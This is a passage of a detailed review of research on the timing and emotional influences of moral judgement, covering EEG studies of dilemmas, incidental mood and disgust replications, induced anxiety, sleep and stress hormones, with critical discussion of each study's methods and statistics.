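About 260 milliseconds after the letters appeared, the voltage at the front of the head reached a positive peak, the P260, which was larger for footbridge-type dilemmas. Slower positive waves followed, and these were larger for trolley-type dilemmas. *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) places these slow waves over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, in three time windows (300–450, 450–600 and 600–750 ms). It adds that Pletti's group found the same pattern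 in a separate study. Just before the key press, a slow negative drift called the readiness potential, which precedes voluntary movements, was also larger for trolley-type dilemmas.

Sarlo and colleagues interpret this as two stages. In the first, people have an immediate emotional reaction as they start to form a preference. The P260 may reflect this reaction. In the second, they think in a more controlled way. Trolley-type dilemmas take up more attention at this stage, which would explain the larger slow waves, and people then find it easier to select and carry out a response. The sequence resembles the dual-process account, in which emotion is fast and calculation is slower.

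Two correlations support the emotional interpretation of the P260. Hundrieser, Mattes and Stahl (2021), in *Predicting participants' attitudes from patterns of event-related potentials*, note that the P260 in Sarlo's study was related to how unpleasant people found their decisions. Jiang, Zhuo and colleagues (2022), in *The Neural Basis of Moral Judgement for Self and for Others*, describe another experiment in which people who are easily distressed by others' suffering had larger P260s in footbridge-type dilemmas.

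Pletti and colleagues suspected that the readiness potential, which precedes the response, is smaller in footbridge-type dilemmas because people's feelings conflict with the option they are about to choose. After each choice, 51 participants rated their anger, disgust, guilt, shame and regret, then rated how they would have felt after choosing the other option. In both types of dilemma, they tended to choose the option with the milder negative emotions. But among the 43 people with usable recordings, these ratings were not significantly related to the size of the readiness potential.

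This null result is weak evidence against the idea, because the groups were so small that they would reveal only a fairly strong relationship. Pletti and colleagues needed at least 30 trials of one type from each person, and 60 trials would have taken more than two hours, so they measured the readiness potential for trolley-type dilemmas in 21 people and for footbridge-type dilemmas in another 22. The link between emotions and choices is also uncertain, because people rated their feelings after choosing and may have reported feelings that justified the choice.

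### Intentional and accidental harm

Some researchers have claimed that moral evaluation starts much earlier than the P260. For *The speed of morality* (2012), Jean Decety and Stephanie Cacioppo showed adults videos of people being hurt by accident, for example by a golf club, or on purpose. They used scalp recordings to estimate where in the brain the response to intentional harm arose. The response appeared first near the right temporoparietal junction, 62 ms after the stimulus, then in the amygdala at 122 ms and the vmPFC at 182 ms. Decety concludes in the University of Chicago's *Moral evaluations of harm are instant and emotional, brain study shows* that "determining intentionality is the first step in moral computations".

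People are unlikely to recognise an intention within 62 ms, because the first visual signals reach the cortex only slightly earlier. Deliberate and accidental blows also look different, so an early difference in the recording could come from posture or movement. Scalp recordings are also least able to locate activity deep in the brain, where the amygdala lies.

Hesse, Mikulan and colleagues avoided the problem of location in *Early detection of intentional harm in the human amygdala* by recording from electrodes inside the brain. Intentional harm produced activity in the amygdala within about 200 ms, and this activity predicted whether people would classify the event as intentional. This makes an early amygdala response much more credible, though it does not support the earlier 62 ms response.

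Cenka, Spaccasassi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation*, found the opposite order in 66 adults. Participants saw scenes of intentional harm, accidental harm and neutral actions, and only had to say whether each scene was indoors or outdoors. Brain responses to harm differed from responses to neutral actions at about 170 and 250 ms, but responses to intentional and accidental harm differed only at about 400 ms. This suggests that people register that someone is hurt before they register whether the harm was intended. The indoor–outdoor question may have delayed the response to intention by diverting attention. Still, the sample was large for ERP research and the analysis did not rely on time windows chosen in advance, so 400 ms is the safer estimate for people who are not trying to judge.

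### Statements that clash with a reader's values

All these experiments used different scenes or stories for the two conditions. Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, avoided this by giving the same statements to readers with opposite values. They recruited 21 members of a strict Christian party in the Netherlands and 22 non-religious voters, all men because the party admitted only men at the time. The men read statements one word at a time, such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable/unacceptable course of action". "Acceptable" clashed with the Christian readers' values and agreed with those of the non-religious readers, while "unacceptable" did the reverse.

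Objectionable words changed the recording in three periods. Between 200 and 250 ms the voltage was more positive. Around 400 ms it was more negative. This is an effect on the N400, a negative deflection that grows when a word is hard to fit into its context, such as "dog" in "He took his coffee with cream and dog". Between 500 and 650 ms the voltage was again more positive. Van Berkum and colleagues identify this as a late positive potential (LPP), a long positive deflection that starts 300 to 500 ms after a stimulus and is larger for emotional pictures and words. Each difference was about half a microvolt, and all three shrank to about a third of a microvolt when the analysis included mild opinions as well as strong ones.

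The same words had no such effects when they came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia". This control is better than any in the dilemma studies, and it shows that the men were responding to a clash with their own views. However, they had read the word "euthanasia" more than half a second before the decisive word, and most of them probably already had an opinion. The 200 ms is therefore how long it takes to notice a conflict with a known opinion, and working out what to think about an unfamiliar dilemma may take much longer.

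### Action, omission and a car's decision

Leng and colleagues studied the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Seventeen students read about a protagonist in an emergency, then saw what he did and said whether they agreed with it. In one scenario, a doctor could save five patients by cutting off a sixth patient's blood transfusion (doing harm), by giving up that patient's treatment (allowing harm) or by asking colleagues for help (no harm). In a pilot study, 44 other students approved of doing harm in 13% of their answers, of allowing harm in 27% and of the harmless solution in 93%.

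Allowing harm produced a larger medial frontal negativity than either of the other conditions. This component, which Leng and colleagues also call the N450, is a negative deflection over the front and centre of the head that peaks about 450 ms after a stimulus. Researchers associate it with conflict and mental effort. Allowing harm also produced a smaller LPP. Leng and colleagues treat both components as signs of controlled thinking, but on that interpretation the larger N450 would mean that people thought harder about omissions, while the smaller LPP would mean that they thought less.

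The wording makes either result hard to interpret. The researchers aligned the recordings to the verb, which appeared a second and a half before its object, so they compared responses to "cutting off" with responses to "giving up". The two phrases differ in much more than whether the doctor acts. The stories also differed, because the doctor was short of blood in one and short of staff in the other.

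Jiang and colleagues, also with 17 participants, asked people to judge whether it was appropriate for themselves, or for a man called Zhangsan, to sacrifice one person or to do nothing. A late positivity at 500–900 ms was larger when Zhangsan made the sacrifice than when the participants did. No earlier component differed. Thinking about who acted seems to affect only the later part of the response, although with so few people the study could have missed a modest early difference.

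*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, 2025) adapted the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Thirty-four participants saw pictures of such accidents, made their own choice, then saw the decision of the car's supposed AI. They mostly preferred to spare larger groups over smaller ones, humans over pets, and pedestrians over passengers. They rated the AI's decision as much less acceptable when it differed from their own.

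Disagreement with the AI increased the P3 and the LPP (500–900 ms). The P3 is a positive peak roughly 300 to 400 ms after a stimulus, and is typically larger for rare or unpredictable events. Bertheau and colleagues link both components to how significant a stimulus is to the viewer, and suggest that a vehicle might one day use them to detect that its passenger objects. But they compared only decisions that matched the participant's choice with decisions that did not, so the response may not be specific to moral disagreement. People might also show it when a computer disagrees with them about the best route to the station.

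### Theta and alpha rhythms

Averaging also cancels out any rhythm whose peaks come at different times on different trials, so researchers measure rhythms trial by trial. They calculate power, the strength of a rhythm in a given frequency range, and phase coherence, how closely its peaks line up across trials.

Wolff, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues (2019), in *Interindividual neural differences in moral decision-making*, used these measures to study hard and easy cases. Participants read a footbridge-type story, then saw rows of stick figures representing the people killed and the people saved. The researchers showed each ratio ten times to find the point at which each person stopped accepting the trade. For example, someone might accept three deaths to save nine people but not four deaths to save eight. In the EEG session, each person saw the two ratios on either side of this threshold. They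 also saw two ratios that were the same for everyone, one death to save eleven people and ten deaths to save two.

People took 902 ms on average for ratios near their threshold and 763 ms for the others. Near the threshold, the P300 (another name for the P3) was smaller and the late part of the LPP was larger. Alpha power (7–13 Hz) also differed between these hard ratios and the easy ones. People with a larger alpha difference slowed down more for hard ratios (r = 0.50), and those who reported more distress had a smaller alpha difference (r = −0.40).

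Much of this activity came too late to influence the answer. One alpha difference appeared at 430–680 ms, but the others began at 970 ms or later, and the late LPP window ran from 1,000 to 2,000 ms, by which time most people had pressed the key. Wolff and colleagues also found higher phase coherence for hard ratios in the first 160 ms, at 3 to 6 cycles per second. One cycle at those frequencies lasts 167 to 333 ms, so the estimate rests on less than one cycle. They acknowledge that the number of cycles was low.

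A later project found a more direct relationship between brain rhythms and people's answers. CORDIS's *The role of social presence on moral decision-making* summarises YourMorals, an EU-funded project that ran from 2024 to January 2026. Its researchers recorded theta rhythms (4 to 8 cycles per second) over the middle of the frontal area, where theta power commonly rises when people face conflicting responses. Theta power was higher when participants gave utilitarian answers than deontological ones, though one passage of the summary limits this to footbridge-type dilemmas.

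The project also tested whether being watched affects moral judgement. An experimenter stood behind the participant in one study (83 people) and beside the participant in another (32 people). Observed participants read the dilemmas more slowly, but their answers, decision times and theta effect did not change significantly. This is some evidence that moral answers in a laboratory do not depend on whether an experimenter is watching, but the researchers have not yet published the full analysis, and 32 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

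Contrary to the CORDIS summary, the theta result does not confirm that people must override an emotional reaction to give a utilitarian answer, because theta power also rises during conflicts that involve little emotion, such as the Stroop task.

### Problems with the two-stage reading

Sarlo and colleagues timed the P260 from the slide that signalled participants to answer, which contained only two letters. By then participants had read about the lion and the tower, and many may have reacted, or even decided, several seconds earlier. The P260 may therefore not show how quickly people react emotionally to a dilemma, as Sarlo and colleagues propose. It may come from thinking of the push again or from paying closer attention to an unpleasant prompt. The slow waves have a similar problem. If people reject pushing while they are still reading but remain unsure about the fire doors, they would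 do more thinking after the letters appeared in the trolley-type case, even if emotion and calculation had begun together in both cases.

The content of the stories may also matter. Pletti's two examples are almost the same length in English, but the fire doors save six people and the push saves four. Being mauled by a lion is also a more gruesome death than being trapped in a burning building. Horne and Powell found differences in gore and harm throughout Greene's dilemmas, and such differences could also explain a larger P260.

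Testing several time windows raises the risk of a false positive, just as testing many voxels does. At the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five independent windows and 64% with twenty. Testing only the place where the curves differ most carries much the same risk as testing every window. Leng and colleagues chose their windows by visual inspection, then used the electrodes where each component was largest, which is less risky than choosing where the conditions differ most. Jiang and colleagues chose frontal electrodes partly because difference maps showed the conditions diverging there. Choosing electrodes this way makes a significant result more likely even if the difference is noise.

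Cenka and colleagues used a method that avoids this. They compared the conditions at all electrodes and time points, and grouped neighbouring differences into clusters. They then shuffled the condition labels many times to see how large a cluster chance alone would produce, and counted only larger clusters as findings.

A valid difference still needs an interpretation, and researchers have explained larger late positivities in very different ways:

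| Study | Late positivity was larger for | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Van Berkum and colleagues | Words that clash with the reader's values | Emotion draws extra attention |
| Leng and colleagues | Doing harm, compared with allowing it | Controlled, "rational" thinking |
| Jiang and colleagues | Another person's sacrifice, compared with one's own | Controlled thinking about other minds |
| Bertheau and colleagues | An AI decision that differs from one's own | The event is significant to the viewer |

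Yoder and Decety compared reactions to helpful and harmful acts in *Spatiotemporal neural dynamics of moral judgment*, and linked the LPP to cognitive appraisal and earlier components to emotion. This fits the two-stage reading, but Van Berkum's explanation reverses it by linking the late component to emotion. Early positive peaks are also hard to interpret. Hundrieser and colleagues point out that a frontal peak at around 200 ms also varies with attention, memory and sentence context, so a larger P260 may reflect something surprising or important but not upsetting.

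Van Berkum and colleagues had not predicted the early positivity they found. Their preferred explanation is that the early and late positivities may be a single long LPP, which the N400 briefly cancels because it has the opposite sign. This creates a further difficulty for any account in stages. If one continuous response can look like two, an early peak followed by a later wave is not enough to show that an emotional stage gives way to a controlled one.

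### Predicting one person's answer

No single component has been shown to predict how a particular person will answer a particular dilemma. In the closest attempt, which used opinions instead of dilemmas, Hundrieser and colleagues had 60 people, mostly students in Cologne, read sentences such as "Wars are acceptable" one word at a time and then answer yes or no. For each person, they trained a program on the voltages from 61 electrodes in 90% of the trials and tested whether it could identify the answers in the remaining 10%. It did better than chance with recordings from 180–260 ms and 470–490 ms after the decisive word. The yes and no buttons appeared at least a second later, on randomly chosen sides, so the program could not have been detecting that the person was preparing a particular hand movement.

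The program used the pattern across the whole scalp, and a single component predicted the answer much less accurately. At the two electrodes above the eyes, the average voltage at 180–260 ms was 2.66 microvolts before a "no" and 0.71 before a "yes", a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. If such differences follow a normal distribution, about 36% of people would show the reverse pattern, even after averaging over their trials. On a single trial, with background activity of 20 microvolts, guessing the answer from this voltage would be correct about 52% of the time. At 470–490 ms, the average voltages did not differ significantly.

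Hundrieser and colleagues also report that the program could classify someone as for or against a topic from 170 ms after the topic word, before the rest of the sentence appeared. This result is less convincing because the program could succeed by distinguishing the words themselves. For a person who opposes war and supports abortion rights, every trial with "war" has one label and every trial with "abortion" has the other. The words for topics that people supported were also 1.6 letters longer on average. Hundrieser and colleagues reply that the effects appeared before even the shortest word had left the screen, but a long word looks different from a short one as soon as it appears. The yes–no result is less open to this objection because "acceptable" can lead to either answer, depending on the topic.

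Even the yes–no result applies only to settled opinions. The researchers kept a topic only if the person took the same side in nearly all of its ten sentences, and they removed the one or two answers that did not fit. They therefore left out the cases in which a person's answers varied, where a passing mood seems most likely to make a difference.

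## Mood and emotions unrelated to the question being judged

Researchers can test whether emotion affects moral judgement by changing people's incidental mood, meaning a mood unrelated to the question being judged. They put people in a good or bad mood and then give everyone the same dilemma, so the dilemma cannot explain any difference between the groups' answers. Emotions caused by the dilemma are harder to test this way, because researchers can hardly alter someone's horror at pushing a man off a footbridge without altering the case itself.

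### Inducing a mood and checking that it worked

Researchers induce moods with pictures, film clips, music, written texts or personal memories. Because moods fade, many experiments combine two methods or keep one going throughout. In *Effects of Sadness and Fear on Moral Judgments in Public Emergency Events* (2024), the sad group watched a news report about the Wenchuan earthquake, then heard the theme from *Schindler's List* while they judged dilemmas. The comparison group watched a news report about confirmed COVID-19 cases and heard a piece by John Adams. If the COVID-19 report worried viewers, the experiment compared sadness with mild anxiety rather than with a neutral mood.

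Schär, Vehlen and colleagues (2022), in *Guilt is effectively induced by a written auto-biographical essay*, induced guilt by giving men ten minutes to write about a time they had wronged someone close to them and damaged the relationship. The instructions did not mention guilt, shame or morality, and the researchers promised not to ask what the men had written. Before and after writing, the men rated nine feelings, including guilt, shame, anger and happiness, on scales from 0 to 10. Guilt rose sharply in both groups that wrote these essays (effect sizes of r = 0.71 and 0.67) but not significantly in a group that wrote about an everyday encounter with a stranger (r = 0.08). Later in the session, the men spent 30 seconds recalling their essays to revive the feeling.

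Measuring several feelings helps because few procedures produce only one. A man who remembers betraying his brother may feel ashamed and angry with himself as well as guilty. The memory also reminds him of the rule he broke. If he then judges other people's wrongdoing more strictly, that reminder may be the cause, rather than his guilt.

Deciding when to measure mood is also hard. Participants who rate their mood before judging the dilemmas may guess the experiment's purpose, or realise that the music caused their mood and discount it. If they rate it afterwards, the mood may have faded or the dilemmas may have changed it.

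### Three ways a mood could affect a judgement

People often judge how bad something is by how they feel about it, and they can mistake a mood for part of that reaction. Someone cheered up by music may find the thought of pushing the man less horrible than usual and conclude that pushing him is not so wrong. If mood affects judgement this way, its effect should shrink when people realise where the mood came from.

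Mood could also change how people think. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) summarise research suggesting that people in bad moods focus on details and reason analytically, while people in good moods pay more attention to superficial information. According to the dual-process account, less careful reasoning should lead to fewer utilitarian answers, so a cheerful person should be less willing to push.

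A third possibility is that mood affects how people judge whichever option they have in mind. Scientific American's *How Your Moral Decisions are Shaped by a Bad Mood* describes earlier research in which good moods made people trust the thought they were having and bad moods made them doubt it. A happy person should therefore be more likely to approve of pushing when asked whether it is appropriate to push, because the question brings pushing to mind, and more likely to approve of doing nothing when asked whether it is appropriate *not* to push.

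### Amusement, mirth and elevation

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2006) showed 79 people five minutes of either comedy or a documentary, then gave them the footbridge and switch dilemmas. About 24% of those who watched the comedy approved of pushing the man, compared with about 8% of those who watched the documentary. Answers to the switch dilemma did not differ significantly. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that the good mood had offset people's negative reaction to pushing. This fits the idea that mood serves as information, and is the opposite of what careless thinking should produce. However, the difference between the groups amounts to only about seven people. Besides making people happy, comedy also encourages them to take things less seriously.

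Nina Strohminger and colleagues (2011) compared mirth with elevation, the uplifting feeling people get from witnessing great goodness. Mirth made people more willing to accept violations of moral rules, while elevation made them less willing. Since both emotions are pleasant, a good mood in general cannot explain why their effects differed. The researchers also found that how pleasant people felt had no separate effect.

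Bernhard Pastötter and colleagues (2013) tested whether the wording of the question matters. According to Scientific American, participants in the positive group listened to Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik* and wrote about a happy memory. The negative group had Barber's *Adagio for Strings* and an unhappy memory, and the neutral group had Kraftwerk's "Pocket Calculator" and a neutral one. Everyone then read the footbridge dilemma. Some participants had to say whether it was appropriate to be active and push the man, and others whether it was appropriate to be passive and not push him. The three accounts make different predictions for happy participants:

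| How a good mood acts | Appropriate to push? | Appropriate not to push? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes pushing feel less horrible | More "yes" | More "no" |
| It makes people reason less carefully | More "no" | More "yes" |
| It supports the option in the question | More "yes" | More "yes" |

Happy participants said "yes" more often to both questions, and unhappy participants said "yes" less often to both. This supports the third account and offers another explanation for Valdesolo and DeSteno's result if they asked only about pushing. But happy people may be more agreeable and say "yes" more often to anything. A modified information account could also explain the pattern, if people mistake their mood for a reaction to whichever option the question mentions.

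In *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018) ran the experiments with happy and neutral music described earlier and estimated the three CNI parameters: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and preference for inaction (I). Only N fell in the happy students, which is hard to reconcile with Pastötter's results. Participants in CNI studies judge whether it is acceptable to act. If a good mood supports the option in the question, happy students should have favoured action in all four versions of a scenario, which would have lowered I.

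Gawronski and Ng argue that this also counts against Valdesolo and DeSteno's explanation. Someone who feels less horror at causing harm should be more willing to act in general, which again means a lower I. They suggest that happiness instead weakens people's negative reaction to violating a norm, whether they violate it by acting or by doing nothing.

The six experiments by Gawronski and colleagues also tested sadness and anger, and Gawronski and Ng describe single studies of envy and guilt by other researchers. Neither these four emotions nor happiness significantly changed sensitivity to consequences (C) or the general preference for inaction (I).

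| Emotion | How researchers induced it | Participants | Effect on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Music | 248 | Lower |
| Sadness | Music | 239 | Not significant |
| Anger | Music | 240 | Not significant |
| Envy | Imagining and writing about a competitive situation | 164 | Lower |
| Guilt | Writing about a personal memory | 170 | Higher |

The null results for sadness and anger rule out large effects but not small ones. An experiment with about 240 people split into two groups will usually detect a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, but it will often miss a difference half that size. If the results for envy and guilt hold up, these two unpleasant emotions have opposite effects, so bad moods do not make people stricter in general. However, the comparison groups in those two studies wrote about the lab room, so the groups differed in writing topic as well as emotion.

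### Disgust and its replications

For years, the best-known evidence that incidental emotion makes moral judgement harsher came from experiments on disgust. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word ("take" for some, "often" for others). People judged wrongdoing in a story more severely when the story contained their word. A few even condemned a student called Dan, who had only organised discussions that would interest both professors and students, and one wrote that he seemed to be up to something.

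Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) ran four experiments that induced disgust with a foul smell, a filthy workspace, a disgusting memory or a film clip. Disgust made judgements harsher mainly among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. Kendall Eskine and colleagues (2011) gave 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water before they judged six acts. Wrongness ratings averaged about 78 out of 100 after the bitter drink and about 60 after the other two, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

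Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) gathered all the experiments they could find, published or not, in which people felt incidental disgust before or while making moral judgements. Across 50 studies, disgust made judgements harsher by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations. They also found signs that studies with null results were missing, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to −0.01.

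Small experiments make this kind of bias likely. With 19 people in each of two groups, as in Eskine's study, a difference must reach about 0.66 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.11, any significant result from an experiment of that size will exaggerate the effect at least sixfold. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be far too high. Researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.11 reliably.

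Schnall and her colleagues replied that an overall average hides effects that occur only in certain people, such as those who are very aware of their bodies. David Johnson and colleagues (2016) tested this by repeating the disgusting-memory experiment with more than 1,000 people in total. They found no effect of disgust, even among participants with high bodily awareness.

Landy and Goodwin had found the largest effects for disgusting tastes and smells, so the bitter drink was among the methods most likely to produce an effect. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) coordinated a direct replication of Eskine's experiment with 11 samples and 1,137 participants. The combined effect was close to zero and not significant. This is stronger evidence than the correction for publication bias, which depends on assumptions about missing studies, because Ghelfi and colleagues reported all 11 samples regardless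 of the result.

On average, incidental disgust probably has little or no effect on moral judgement, though disgust at the act itself could still matter. The failed replications are also a reason to doubt the study of amusement, because its sample of 79 people is much closer in size to Eskine's than to Ghelfi's.

### Anxiety under threat of shock

The disgust experiments tested one case of the emotion amplification hypothesis, which holds that negative emotions strengthen people's intuitive moral reactions. If it is right, anxious people should judge immoral acts more harshly than calm people do. Cheng, Wu and Cui (2025), in *Moral judgement under induced anxiety*, compared this prediction with the opposite one, that anxiety takes up mental capacity and so makes people less sensitive to immoral acts.

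The participants were 36 students at Shenzhen University, screened to exclude people with very high trait anxiety or depression scores. Each student first received electric shocks of increasing strength until they rated one 8 on a scale where 9 meant unbearable pain. In some blocks, a coloured frame on the screen meant that shocks of this strength might come, up to four in all. In the other blocks, a different colour meant that the student was safe. Half the students began with the threat blocks and half with the safe ones.

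The students read short Chinese sentences, one segment at a time, about what somebody had done. The sentences came in pairs that described the same situation but ended in opposite verbs, so only the last word showed whether the act was moral or immoral. There were 60 moral and 60 immoral sentences, and 240 trials, 60 in each combination of context and type of act. After 12 trials in each combination, the students rated how they felt about the act, from 1 (extremely unpleasant) to 9 (extremely pleasant).

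The threat made the students moderately anxious. On a nine-point scale, their anxiety averaged 4.16 under threat and 2.39 when they were safe. Spontaneous skin conductance responses, small changes in sweating that indicate arousal, were about twice as frequent under threat (49.7 versus 23.1).

The students found immoral acts less unpleasant under threat (mean rating 2.66) than when they were safe (2.16), contrary to the amplification hypothesis. Their ratings of moral acts hardly differed (7.44 and 7.39). The interaction between context and type of act was only just significant (p = 0.04).

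Cheng and colleagues also recorded event-related potentials from the last word of each sentence. They measured the N1, an early negative peak that they link to attention, at 120–140 ms. It was larger for immoral acts than for moral ones under threat (−3.25 and −2.40 microvolts), but not when the students were safe. They interpret this as anxious people quickly noticing a social threat. However, the effect of threat on this difference was no longer significant once they took into account whether a student had begun with threat or safety (p = 0.11). Threat also did not significantly change the difference between moral and immoral acts in the P2 (210–240 ms) or in the P600, a positive wave measured at 500–800 ms.

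The N400 result remained significant after the same check (p = 0.011). When the students were safe, this negative deflection was larger for immoral words (−3.23 microvolts) than for moral ones (−2.11), as in the Dutch study of statements that clash with readers' values. Under threat, both averages were close to −3, and the difference disappeared. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anxiety impairs the processing needed to take in the meaning of immoral acts.

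The voltages do not fit this explanation very well. The response to *immoral* words hardly changed between the two contexts. The difference disappeared because the response to *moral* words grew by almost one microvolt. In the ratings, however, feelings about immoral acts changed while those about moral acts stayed the same. So the N400 result does not explain the change in the ratings.

Another, simpler explanation for the ratings is that reading about somebody else's bad behaviour may not seem very unpleasant compared with an electric shock. The experiment had no sentences about unpleasant events without a moral aspect, such as a bad smell, so it cannot show whether anxiety affects moral reactions in particular. The students also never rated how wrong the acts were, so they may have condemned them just as strongly while feeling less upset. The results are evidence against the idea that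 anxiety always amplifies negative reactions, but they do not show that it makes moral judgements more lenient.

### Judging oneself and others in a bad mood

A bad mood might make people harsher towards others and more lenient towards themselves. A study that averaged the two could then find no effect. Sun and colleagues looked for this double standard among 208 Chinese students. After viewing either frightening and violent pictures or neutral ones, the students rated how acceptable wrongdoing was when they did it and when others did. The researchers measured hypocrisy as the rating for oneself minus the rating for others.

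Sun and colleagues also measured behaviour in a further experiment with 211 students. Each student had to divide two tasks, a picture-matching game and maths problems, between themselves and another participant, who did not exist. They could assign the tasks directly or choose a random draw, which always gave them the maths. The researchers counted students as hypocrites if they chose the draw but still took the game.

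Both experiments also varied what the students did before judging or choosing. Some memorised a complicated string of letters and numbers, and others did a tiring version of the Stroop task. A control group memorised an easy string, such as "3333333".

| Other task | Gap between self and others: neutral mood | Gap: bad mood | Took the game after the draw: neutral mood | Took the game: bad mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
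| Easy string | 0.55 | 0.99 | 48% | 80% |
| Complicated string | 0.01 | 1.24 | 11% | 83% |
| Stroop task | 0.84 | 1.41 | 74% | 79% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that people need to reason to excuse their own behaviour, and that remembering a complicated string leaves them no capacity to do so. They think a bad mood restores deliberate reasoning. But students in a bad mood still had to remember the string, so it is unclear where the extra capacity would come from.

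The effects are also suspiciously large. Across all three tasks, the bad mood widened the gap between self and others by about 1.9 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment without any mood induction, the Stroop task widened it by 1.6. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories test whether tiring people's self-control impairs their performance on a later task, and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their large effects might come from sampling error or outliers.

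The mood scores in the 208-student experiment must have been calculated differently from the paper's description. In that description, students rated ten negative feelings from 1 to 5, so the lowest possible total is 10, but the two mood groups averaged 9.6 and 7.4 before they saw any pictures. In the task-sharing experiment, the percentages leave out 54 students who assigned the tasks directly. They made that decision after viewing the pictures, so if mood influenced it, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. A large preregistered replication, which Sun and colleagues also recommend, would be needed before these results could be relied on.

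### Emotional reactions and choices after a nap

Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017), in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, tried to change emotional reactions without inducing a mood. Because rapid eye movement (REM) sleep may help to calm emotional memories, they expected people to find sacrificial dilemmas less upsetting and give more utilitarian answers after a nap with REM sleep.

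Sixty students in Padua made choices in 12 sacrificial dilemmas at 9 a.m. and in 12 comparable ones at 5 p.m. After each choice, they rated how unpleasant and arousing the decision had felt, and how morally acceptable the sacrifice was. Forty of them napped around midday, and recordings showed that 17 of the 40 had some REM sleep while the other 23 had none.

Sacrificial choices did not change significantly in any group. In footbridge-type dilemmas, students who stayed awake chose the sacrifice 12% of the time in the morning and 9% in the afternoon, while those who had REM sleep chose it 14% and 11% of the time. Average emotional reactions did not change reliably either, so the study did not really test whether a change in emotion alters choices. The emotional effect in the paper's title is a correlation among the 17 students who had REM sleep. Those with stronger theta rhythms during REM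 sleep found footbridge-type decisions more unpleasant in the afternoon than in the morning (r = −0.66 between theta power and the change in pleasantness), which is the opposite of the predicted calming effect. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and with 17 people the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.26 and −0.87.

Cellini and colleagues support the null result for choices with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors were below 0.03, favouring no effect by more than 30 to 1. For a single effect, their method calculates the factor as

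e^(χ²/2) / √*n*,

where χ² measures how much the effect improves the statistical model and *n* is the number of observations. Their published figures imply an *n* of about 1,440, which is the total number of answers. If an effect does not improve the model at all (χ² = 0), the formula gives 0.026 for 1,440 answers but 0.13 for 60 people. Counting people, the evidence still favours stable choices, but by about 8 to 1.

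Overall, the students rated sacrifices as less acceptable in the afternoon than in the morning, whether or not they had slept. A student could therefore judge a sacrifice more severely and still make the same choice. The published averages contain one exception, a rise from 2.80 to 3.50 for footbridge-type dilemmas in the REM group. This could be a misprint, as the analysis found no significant difference between the groups.

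The pattern was reversed in everyday situations. The students also decided whether they would lie, steal or break other moral rules for their own benefit. They chose to do so about 38% of the time in the morning and 48% in the afternoon, but their ratings of how acceptable such acts were did not change significantly. Sleep cannot explain the increase, because the groups did not differ significantly. Cellini and colleagues suggest that a lie may have seemed trivial after a second round of deciding whether to kill people.

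## Stress hormones, testosterone and oxytocin

The students in Padua who answered dilemmas at 9 a.m. and again at 5 p.m. may have differed between sessions in hormone levels as well as in sleep and mood. Cortisol, which the adrenal glands release in larger amounts during stress, normally peaks soon after waking and falls through the day. Testosterone also falls through the day, at least in men. Hormones like these travel in the blood and act on many organs, including the brain, so they could affect moral judgement even when a person notices no change in mood.

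Freitas and Osório (2022), in *Moral judgment and hormones*, found only 20 studies up to January 2021: six on cortisol, seven on testosterone and related hormones, and seven on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and attachment. Twelve were randomised trials. The trials met an average of 38% of the criteria on a checklist of good practice, and the observational studies met 43%. A testosterone trial by Brannon and colleagues met 79%, but no other trial exceeded 43%. Many trials did not explain how they had randomised people or how many had dropped out. Low scores partly reflect poor reporting, so some of these trials may be sounder than they look.

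### Acute stress

Researchers most often induce acute stress with the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants have a few minutes to prepare a speech, such as a job pitch, which they give to a panel of strangers who do not smile or nod. They then do mental arithmetic aloud for the panel, typically counting down from a large number in awkward steps and starting again after each mistake. A comparison group does easier tasks with nobody judging them. Researchers can track cortisol through saliva samples because it passes from the blood into saliva. In the stress experiments that Freitas and Osório reviewed, cortisol had risen by 34% to 119% on average when the moral questions began.

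Youssef and colleagues (2012) gave the test to 33 students in Trinidad and an easier version to 32 others. The stressed students gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, as did students with a larger cortisol response. Starcke and colleagues (2011) used everyday dilemmas, in which people choose between their own interests and someone else's. Among stressed students, those with more cortisol made fewer altruistic choices in the emotionally charged cases. In three papers published between 2017 and 2021, Singer and colleagues also used everyday dilemmas, but in some of their experiments stressed people made more altruistic choices. The table shows how cortisol correlated with the answers.

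| Study | Participants | More cortisol went with |
|---|---|---|
| Youssef | 65 men and women | Fewer utilitarian answers (r = −0.27) |
| Starcke | 20 stressed men and women | Fewer altruistic choices in emotional cases (r = −0.56) |
| Singer, 2017 | 50 men | More altruistic choices (r = 0.35) |
| Singer, 2020 | 40 men | No significant difference |
| Singer, 2021, first experiment | 99 men and women | No significant difference |
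| Singer, 2021, second experiment | 80 men and women | More altruistic choices, in women only (r = 0.34) |

Starcke's strong correlation comes from 20 people, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.16 and −0.80. It also does not differ significantly from the correlation in the unstressed group (−0.13). Singer's correlations were inconsistent, appearing in men in 2017 but not in 2020, and in women in only one of the two 2021 experiments. Cortisol may still have a modest effect, since samples of this size often miss one, but these results are weak evidence for it.

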